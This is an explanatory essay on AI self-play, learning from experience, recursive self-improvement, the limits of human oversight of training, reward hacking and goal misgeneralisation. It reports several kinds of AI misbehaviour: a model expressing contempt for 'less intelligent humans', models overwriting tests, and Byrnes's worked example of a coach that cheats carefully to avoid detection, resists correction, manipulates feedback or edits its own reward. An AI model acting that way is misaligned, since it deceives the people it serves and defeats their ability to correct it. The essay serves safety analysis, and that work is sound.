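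A model that writes its own practice problems seems to write harder ones as training goes on. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) took 800 deduction problems from different points in one such model's training and tested them all on the same solvers. The later problems were harder and drew longer answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by people. The figures below are average scores in per cent, and the overall gain is the rise in the mean of the two subjects' average scores.

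| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 points |

Among the Qwen Coder models, which had extra pretraining on program code, bigger models gained more overall, entirely because they gained more in mathematics. The gains in programming, the only subject they practised, were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points and did not grow with size. Predicting what small programs do is unlikely to teach a model mathematics from scratch. More plausibly, the larger models had already learned more mathematics from human text, and the practice taught them to work carefully enough to use it.

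Zhao and colleagues trained models on problems the models made themselves, and the results came impressively close to those of the best earlier model of the same size, which was trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. When both started from the same general version of Qwen, Zhao and colleagues' model scored 46.8 overall and the earlier one scored 48.6. Their main claim is that their 7B Coder model scored 50.4, beating the earlier one by 1.8 points. But the Coder model had a different starting point, so its higher score doesn't show that self-made problems are better than human-collected ones.

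Learning what to practise sounds like the most independent part of the system, but it also contributed rather little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, so that the proposer improved only as a side effect, the overall score fell by just 1.4 points. Chae and colleagues changed the proposer's reward so that it was highest for problems solved half the time, and final accuracy fell by about 2 per cent. They nevertheless call the proposer the critical component. It can be critical despite these small drops if the model needs a steady supply of new and harder problems but doesn't need much training to produce them.

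In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, faulty reasoning earned full marks, as it could with the pancake question. The solver had to reconstruct the list-sorting program described above. It made arithmetic mistakes, concluded that the given outputs might be wrong, and "corrected" one of them to 13, though the original 17 was right. The program it wrote was still correct, so the answer earns the full reward under the scoring rule.

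### What Llama wrote at step 132

The "uh-oh moment" came at step 132 of training, when the model based on Llama 3.1 8B was acting as the proposer. Its reasoning included an instruction to design a ludicrously convoluted function whose output would be extremely difficult to work out. The stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The passage sounds less sinister in context, because much of it restates the proposer's assignment in a grandiose tone. Zhao and colleagues told the proposer to write a problem that demands deep reasoning, described the problem as an IQ test for a "test subject", and listed difficulty among the criteria for judging it. The proposer also received a higher reward when the solver usually failed. But Llama added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" on its own.

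This is weak evidence about unfiltered learning, even apart from the missing comparison with Llama before its self-training. Zhao and colleagues report only occasional cases, all from the Llama model. That model also gained the least from the training, which makes it a poor example of self-teaching producing a dangerous mind. The passage is reasoning, not an action, and the problem it led to would still have had to pass the executor's checks. Zhao and colleagues conclude from it only that systems like theirs still need oversight. That seems right, if only because nobody designed the training to detect such passages.

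### The case for leaving human judgement behind

Some researchers believe that human examples and ratings are now the main thing holding AI back. They include David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and his former doctoral supervisor Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces part of their thinking to a short 2019 essay by Sutton. He argued that the biggest advances in AI have come from general learning methods with a lot of computing power, and that these methods eventually outperform systems that rely on researchers' own understanding.

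In a joint 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. That data also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They conclude that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

Their most important argument is about reward. In RLHF, a person usually judges whether an answer is good before anyone acts on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. If Go teachers had scored AlphaGo Zero's moves one by one, they might well have marked down its previously unknown corner variation, and training would then have removed what made it stronger.

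They want *grounded rewards* instead, which come from measuring what happens after the system acts. An expert who scores a cake recipe just by reading it is prejudging, but if somebody bakes the cake and says whether it tasted good, the reward is grounded. So grounded rewards can still come from people, as long as they report how things turned out rather than predict how they will.

Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago, which might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world. A system that never does this would keep repeating the beliefs of its time, including those that later turn out to be wrong.

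This argument is convincing for questions that experiments can settle, such as whether a theory of planetary motion is wrong. It is weaker on questions of value. A health assistant cannot learn from heart rate measurements how much pleasure its user should give up to live longer. Somebody has to decide that, in advance or afterwards.

The ceiling is also less solid than "impenetrable" suggests, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found themselves, such as the solution to a riddle. Raters therefore limit a machine to answers they can recognise as good, which may be well beyond what they could produce. The gap can be enormous in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

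The Go experiments don't test the argument directly either, because the network that lost to AlphaGo Zero had learned by imitating human moves, not from human ratings of its play. AlphaGo Master also learned partly from human games, yet it became much stronger than any human player because it could keep improving through play. The important factor seems to be whether the reward increases when a system improves in ways people did not expect, and a system that starts from human examples can still have such a reward.

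Silver and Sutton concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that systems may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. They expect adjustable rewards and the slowness of physical experiments to limit some of the danger.

### Does self-play teach a language model anything new?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and became stronger than any human player. If language models could do the same for reasoning in general, the worry about machines learning beyond what humans taught them would be much more pressing. The evidence so far suggests less dramatic gains for language models.

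Chae and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 60 per cent of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each, its average score rises from 3.5 to 30 per cent, which looks like a large gain in ability. With 100 attempts at each, the base model averages about 93 per cent and the trained one only 50. Training made the model more reliable on the first problem, which it could already solve sometimes, but it lost the ability to solve the second.

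Two Absolute Zero models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, did better than the base models they were trained from when each model had few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the base models did better, although this difference was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that self-play made good answers more frequent but did not clearly enable the models to solve problems that the base models never could.

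Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which is that RL can reinforce only what the model produces. If the base model gives a solution zero probability, it will never produce that solution or earn a reward for it. Letting the model set its own problems doesn't change this, because it still has to find the solutions itself.

Taken literally, the argument proves very little, because language models normally give every possible text some probability, however tiny. It is stronger in practice, because a model will not find by chance a solution that it would produce once in a trillion attempts. But the model might still reach that solution gradually. AlphaGo Zero started as a random network that would practically never have played a brilliant game by chance. It improved because slightly better moves won slightly more often, and each improvement made the next one easier to find.

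Search may explain the difference. AlphaGo Zero looked ahead at every move, which gave it better moves to copy than its network would have chosen alone, whereas the Absolute Zero Reasoner has only its own attempts and a program that marks them right or wrong. The Reasoner's training was also much shorter. AlphaGo Zero's first run had 700,000 training steps, while the larger Absolute Zero models were still improving after 200. Chae and colleagues, who tested only small models, also found that outputs became less varied during training, which leaves fewer unusual attempts to learn from. Longer training or larger models might change all of this.

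For now, how much a language model can teach itself evidently depends heavily on what it read in pretraining. The same self-play procedure raised the score of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B by 10.2 points but that of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, by only 3.2. The Coder version of Qwen also started with lower mathematics scores than the general version, 23.9 against 27.5, but finished slightly ahead. Chae and colleagues found that self-play left about 46 per cent of the 7B Coder model's weights unchanged.

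Silver is now betting that learning from experience can go much further. *Era of Experience* (2026), a commentary on his work, reports that he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about one billion dollars. That money could pay for far longer training than the Absolute Zero models had, but a health assistant or a laboratory agent would still have no clear test of success like the rules of Go, which determine the winner.

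## Do machines learn too fast for people to check?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Nobody could have reviewed them all, but its developers could easily find out how well it played by having it play a hundred games against an earlier version. People can therefore sometimes check what a machine has learned without following how it learned it. This is much harder when there is no clear score, and the difficulty also depends on what makes the learning fast. A system may gather a lot of experience in a day, run as many copies that learn at once, or share what one copy learned with all the others. Developers may also replace a model before anyone has understood it.

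### Fast per day, slow per example

A person who played ten games of Go every day for 25 years would finish about 91,000 games. AlphaGo Zero averaged 1.6 million a day. Such speed comes largely from running many copies at once, as AlphaZero did on 5,000 chips.

Machines that learn quickly can still need far more examples than a person does. At its average rate, AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.4 million games by the time it overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol, who can hardly have played more than 100,000. Language models similarly read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, whereas children learn to talk from what the people around them say.

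Needing so many examples slows a machine down when examples are scarce or expensive. When they are easy to get, it makes checking harder, because people then have a record of millions of examples to check.

### Hinton's argument about sharing

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the most important difference between machines and people is how they share what they learn. He wrote in the abstract of a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and pool the results by averaging.

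Each copy calculates a change to its weights, and then all the copies apply the average change. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in each of three copies. After processing different pages, the first copy calculates a rise of 0.03, the second a fall of 0.01 and the third a rise of 0.04. The average is a rise of 0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three copies, and each has learned a little from pages that only the others processed.

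Brains cannot do this, because no two have the same connections. A teacher has to produce sentences and hope that the pupil's brain changes in a useful way. Hinton calls this kind of transfer, in which a younger system learns to mimic an older one's outputs, "a slow and painful process".

In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information when they average their changes. A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to notes by Stellar Moments on another of his lectures. One exchange between copies would then carry as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds without a break.

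These figures are very rough. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls digital sharing "millions of times more efficient", while the figure in the Stellar Moments notes is "billions". Neither figure measures how much knowledge is shared. Many of the trillion bits may repeat what other copies also found, and a listener who already understands the situation can learn a great deal from a short sentence such as "the answer key is wrong". But even if Hinton overestimates by a factor of a thousand, copies still share information far faster than people can by talking.

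He draws a more doubtful conclusion from the size of chatbots. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any person. To him, this suggested that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. The comparison does suggest that chatbots store a lot per connection, but they have also read far more than any person, so it doesn't show that they learn more from each page.

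Sharing weights can spread a bad lesson to every copy. If only one copy in a thousand learns it, averaging across the copies shrinks the change to a thousandth of its size. But most copies will learn a cheat that works everywhere, so it will survive the averaging. Sharing also makes inspection easier, because inspectors need to examine only one set of weights, whereas a thousand new doctors must each sit an exam.

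Most chatbots also do not learn this way while people use them. Their weights stay fixed, so information from a conversation with one copy does not reach the others unless developers later choose to train on it.

### How many people would it take to check?

Suppose a training run produces a million episodes a day, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. An agent's episode may include hundreds of commands and web pages, so reading one might take an hour. Reading them all would then take 125,000 people working eight hours a day.

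The developers would probably read a random sample instead. Suppose that in one episode out of 100,000 the model does something bad, such as copying a customer's password into a public file. This happens about ten times a day. The chance that a sample of *n* episodes includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*

A sample of 1,000 episodes takes 125 people a full day to read and has about a 1 per cent chance of including a case of the behaviour. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample has to include about 300,000 episodes, which would take 37,500 people to read in a day. A team that read 1,000 episodes a day would on average find its first case after about 100 days, when about 1,000 cases would already have occurred. These figures are for readers who recognise every case they see. If they overlook half the cases, they need to read twice as much.

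Common behaviour is much easier to find. If the model misbehaves in one episode out of 100, a sample of 300 episodes, which 38 people can read in a day, has a 95 per cent chance of including a case. RL makes rewarded behaviour more common, so developers who read samples will usually notice a rewarded cheat eventually. But by then the model has already learned it, which can happen quickly. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests within about 100 training steps. Sampling is worst at finding behaviour that stays rare, perhaps because it appears only in unusual situations.

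With an automated checker, people can see most of the bad episodes while reading only a small fraction of the total. Suppose the checker reads all million episodes, flags 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones. On a typical day it flags 9 bad episodes and 1,000 harmless ones, and people read only those.

| Method | Episodes that people read each day | Readers | Chance of seeing a bad episode that day |
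|---|---|---|---|
| Small random sample | 1,000 | 125 | 1% |
| Large random sample | 300,000 | 37,500 | 95% |
| Checker, then people | about 1,009 | 126 | 99.99% |

With one extra reader, the chance rises from 1 per cent to near certainty. Readers spend nearly all their time on false alarms, so the false-alarm rate largely determines how many readers the team needs. If the checker wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good episodes, the team would need about 1,250.

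The weak point is the assumption that the checker catches 90 per cent of this particular behaviour. If it can't detect the behaviour, it will miss all ten cases every day, no matter how many episodes it checks. To discover that, people would have to sample the episodes it passed, and they would again need about 300,000. So automated checking mostly solves the problem of volume for bad behaviour that somebody has thought of or that the checker can detect anyway. It helps much less with unexpected behaviour, especially if the checker is a model with the same blind spots.

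### When the model helps to build its successor

Developers can also test the finished model instead of checking most of the training record. The testers then need to finish before the model starts helping to build its successor. If thorough tests take eight weeks and the model starts helping after six, it may influence its successor before the testers have found out what is wrong with it. Luisa Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as each generation of models arrives sooner, people have less time to verify it before it helps with the next.

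The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, which then do the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". People now use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, often without noticing that they disagree. According to a research note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, some people apply the term to any feedback loop in which models help build better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without people.

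By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. No system that a company has publicly disclosed yet meets the strictest definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper from October, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

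### How much of the work is automatic?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most figures. According to its own index, Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people still supervise it.

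Figures for code can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines. At Google, AI writes over 75 per cent of production code, but only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes involve very little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field. People evidently still look at most of the code, even though they no longer type most of it.

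Models do best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But this program starts with a lot of room for improvement. When METR gave six models a training program that was already highly optimised, they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the rest to people.

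Deciding what to try next is the harder skill. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the earlier work, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how each session had ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Five months earlier, the figure for Opus 4.5 was 51 per cent. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests Claude would give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but would often make things worse if it took over from one who isn't.

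Experiments in which a model directly improves itself are still small. In November, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But five of eight sessions ended with the model withdrawing its edit, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another as they would in recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of such work, likewise finds that studies have not yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

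### When would the process sustain itself?

Even complete automation would not guarantee an explosion. Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback has to be. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The authors ask when progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no extra researchers or computing power. In their basic model, this happens when

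*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Each letter is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. The letter *a* is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the speed of further improvements, *c* is the effect of efficiency on the models' capabilities, and *b* is the effect of capabilities on the speed of improvements. When the total exceeds 1, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, so the growth rate keeps rising. When the total is below 1, progress gradually slows unless people add more resources.

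Suppose that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the acceleration dies out. If models became much more useful to researchers, so that *b* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration would sustain itself. A modest change near the threshold can therefore have a large effect.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from real data. They measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale, and concluded that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated that the gain per point since coding agents arrived was about 9 per cent. Compounded over ten points, a 9 per cent gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times for a 15 per cent gain.

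The gap is substantial, but the estimate depends on how much faster engineers reported working, which they tend to overestimate. However, the authors found ample evidence that the return has been rising recently, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### The measurements of autumn 2026

A company's progress can speed up a great deal without passing that threshold, for instance if better tools give a large one-time boost. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this simpler kind of acceleration, which is met when AI is plausibly a substantial reason the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2.

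METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

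The "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The tests mostly cover tasks with clear answers, which RLVR improves most easily. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders still have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence.

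If the doubling is real, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, making methods improve 3 times as fast takes 3², or 9, times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that about 10 times the labour is needed, though this figure is very uncertain.

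Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a factor of 12, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for her calculation. But METR judged the staff estimates very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's calculation is more useful as a warning against reading "twice as fast" as "each researcher does twice as much".

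*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier, it had added to the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. This is a real case of Wiener's late criticism, since test results show a change of pace only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic was late to notice how fast it was moving, which is different from failing to notice that a model had learned something harmful.

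### What slows machines down

Speeding up one part of a process can save only the time that part takes. Suppose a research project takes eight days of programming and two days of waiting for an experiment to run. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, the project would still take two days, so faster programming can make it at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit *Amdahl's law*.

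AI researchers wait mostly for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A thousand automated researchers would still have to share the same chips, and shortages of electricity or money could slow the supply of new ones. METR nevertheless saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

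The time physical experiments take is a stricter limit on how fast machines can learn, and Silver and Sutton count on it to contain some of the danger. A thousand copies of a farming agent could advise a thousand apple growers and pool what they learned, but each would have to wait for the harvest. This limit protects people more from sudden leaps in farming or medicine than from leaps in AI itself, because AI research happens mostly on computers.

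The remaining limit is the time people take to decide. Anthropic reports that its engineers' review of code has already become a bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, which the company estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The limit will last only as long as people insist on it, because companies under pressure will be tempted to remove such bottlenecks.

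Some are trying to give people more time to check. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's policy, the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In the invented example, a team reading 1,000 random episodes a day would have about a 13 per cent chance of finding the one-in-100,000 behaviour within 14 days, 45 per cent within 60 and 59 per cent within 90. A checker that recognised the behaviour would probably find it on the first day.

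## What objectives do systems learn when people do not judge each step?

People who cannot read every episode have to rely on training to give the system a good goal. It is hard to discuss whether training will do this, because "goal" can mean four different things. A user might, for example, ask an AI fitness coach to "improve my fitness".

- The *intended goal* is what the user wants, which is to be healthier and still enjoy life.
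- The *written reward* is what a program measures, perhaps steps on a wrist tracker, hours of sleep and resting heart rate.
- The *value function* is the coach's learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring.
- The *learned objective* is what the trained coach in fact pursues.

The written reward can miss part of the intended goal, since no tracker measures enjoyment. The value function can misjudge the reward, because the coach learns it from limited experience. In a common method called temporal difference learning, each step adjusts the estimate *V* for the current situation:

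*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + *α* · (*r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now))

Here *r* is the reward just received and *α* sets the step size. The usual formula also discounts later rewards. Suppose the coach estimates that an evening walk will bring 4 points. The user walks, which earns 3 points, and the coach values the next situation, a pleasantly tired user, at 2. The total is 5, so with *α* at 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.1. Samuel's checkers program learned in much the same way.

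This rule uses only situations the coach has reached. But a coach that plans has to compare its options before any reward arrives, so it uses their estimated values. If a plan is unlike anything the coach has tried, the estimate may be badly wrong.

Such a planner learns to pursue roughly whatever its value function rates highly. Silver and Sutton note that RLHF let developers avoid value functions by relying on human experts, so the objective is harder to identify in language models. If a language model has an objective, it is somewhere in the weights of its policy, and it may be little more than a collection of habits.

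### A high score in the wrong race

The best-known example of a faulty reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that OpenAI trained an agent to play in 2016. OpenAI wanted the agent to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

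This is *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. The agent learned the reward well, so a better learner would have circled too. The test-tampering model in the KL example had the same problem.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the usual remedy the debugging loop. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, and if they dislike the result, switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) suggests correcting the boat's behavior by rewarding progress around the course or removing the targets. Either change is easy to make once somebody has seen that the boat is on fire and going in circles.

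### The right reward and the wrong lesson

A system can also learn the wrong objective from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin in that position and then tested them on levels where it was somewhere else. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

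This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal. If the coin had been elsewhere on 5 levels out of 100, an agent that always ran right might have earned 95 points and one that went for the coin 100. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin on even a small share of the training levels made agents miss it much less often.

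Nobody could have found this fault by watching the training, because both kinds of agent would have behaved identically and earned full reward. Someone had to think of moving the coin to expose it. That is easy in a game with one coin, but an AI fitness coach's training may contain hundreds of such coincidences, and its developers would have to guess which ones matter.

Byrnes gives a human example, treating the brain as a reinforcement learner whose innate rewards include pleasure. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would give them a large reward, but their value function has never learned from the drug and rates taking it as bad. Some people with an alcohol problem even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer who relied on the reward to control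 a system would be alarmed if the system did the same.

Byrnes also argues that misgeneralisation usually corrects itself if the agent keeps learning. A CoinRun agent that kept training after the coin moved would soon learn that running right no longer earned a reward. He makes an exception for irreversible actions, such as an agent copying itself to another computer, and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. For example, someone who never tries a drug never receives the reward that would change their mind about it. Most chatbots stop learning on release, so they do not correct themselves this way, though agents that keep learning can also drift.

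### A reward that the user can correct

Rewards based on measured results still leave the problem of choosing what to measure. In their April 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton propose letting the user adjust the reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output the reward as a single number. That reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

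The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would change how it chose and combined the signals. Silver and Sutton call this a *two-level optimisation*. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements,

*r* = *w*₁ · steps + *w*₂ · sleep + *w*₃ · heart-rate score

At the lower level, the agent learns to increase *r*. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights *w* so that the agent's behaviour pleases the user. If the coach starts with nearly all the weight on steps, it may recommend midnight walks. When the user complains of being tired, the system raises the weight on sleep, and the coach stops recommending them. The coach may learn from thousands of measurements between user comments, so a little human judgement can guide a lot of automatic learning.

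Silver and Sutton think this could make experiential agents safer in some ways than systems with a fixed objective. An agent could notice that it was distressing people and change its behavior. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", but expect that trial and error can often correct a bad reward before it does great harm.

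Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but he thinks the proposal would produce agents with no concern for whether people live or die. An AI health coach rewarded for steps on a tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. A sufficiently powerful coach could force the user to exercise forever and stop anyone from switching it off.

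He reads the upper level as a small learning system that chooses the weights on perhaps a hundred signals, guided by buttons marked "good" and "bad". He admits that he may have misunderstood the proposal, which is only a sketch. But he argues that if every combination of signals in this "100-dimensional snake pit" leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing among them more cleverly does not help.

If the coach can only send messages, most combinations of steps, sleep and heart rate the coach might pursue are harmless, and the worst are annoying. They become dangerous when the coach can hire people, move money or lock doors. Byrnes accepts that the debugging loop works today and will keep working for some time, but he denies that we can infer much from its success now about those later systems.

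### Would the coach accept correction?

Correction works only if the coach allows it. Byrnes argues that a capable planner will treat an expected correction like any other obstacle, much as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. A coach that expects its user to object to the paint shaker may plan around the objection, most simply by hiding the shaker.

An invented year of coaching shows how this could happen. The coach counts future points by its present reward, and it has three plans.

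| Plan | Points per week | What the user does | Points over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 10 | Nothing | 520 |
| Crude cheating | 30 | Notices after 2 weeks and makes the coach return to honest coaching | 560 |
| Careful cheating | 20 | Never notices | 1,040 |

A coach that does not foresee the user's reaction expects 1,560 points from crude cheating. It tries this, and the user catches and corrects it after two weeks, much as Silver and Sutton hope. A coach that foresees the reaction chooses careful cheating instead. Better planning makes the problem worse here, because the user sees only plausible numbers and a polite coach.

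In this example, the risk of being caught could also prevent the cheating. If the user discovered the careful cheating after 26 weeks and got rid of the coach, the plan would earn 520 points, no more than honest coaching. Any earlier discovery would make honesty the better plan. But the coach would then be honest because it expected checks, and it might stop being honest if it found a way around them.

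The coach has a reason to resist correction only because it evaluates the future by its present reward. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could be the agent's overall objective. A complaint would then directly lower the coach's reward, so it would aim to satisfy the user. Byrnes replies that it could get even more reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. Using violence to do this would require a very powerful coach, but milder manipulation, such as flattery, would not.

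Even if the reward were right, the value function might be wrong. Suppose the coach has never had the chance to edit its own reward, and its value function wrongly rates doing so as an excellent way to improve fitness. If the coach then edits the reward, the reward can no longer be relied on to correct the value function. This is Byrnes's exception for irreversible actions. The upper level of the proposal matters most for these actions, but it is also least useful for them.

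Byrnes considers making the goals short-term, such as "improve my fitness over the next hour". A coach with only an hour has little reason to take over anyone's life, but it also has little reason to suggest a training plan that takes six months to work. Long-term planning of this kind is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents.

### The norms that come with human text

Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to expect future agents to be polite just because today's chatbots mostly are, since chatbots pick up much of their behaviour in pretraining. If people in the training text usually apologise after breaking something, the model will tend to copy that norm and apologise too, even though it receives no reward for doing so.

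An agent that learned only by reinforcement would learn facts from watching people, but not norms. Byrnes imagines it watching a man queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream and that nobody minds. This gives it a reason to queue if it wants ice cream and has no better way to get it, but no reason to think that pushing in is wrong. Most people feel that it is wrong, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write into a reward.

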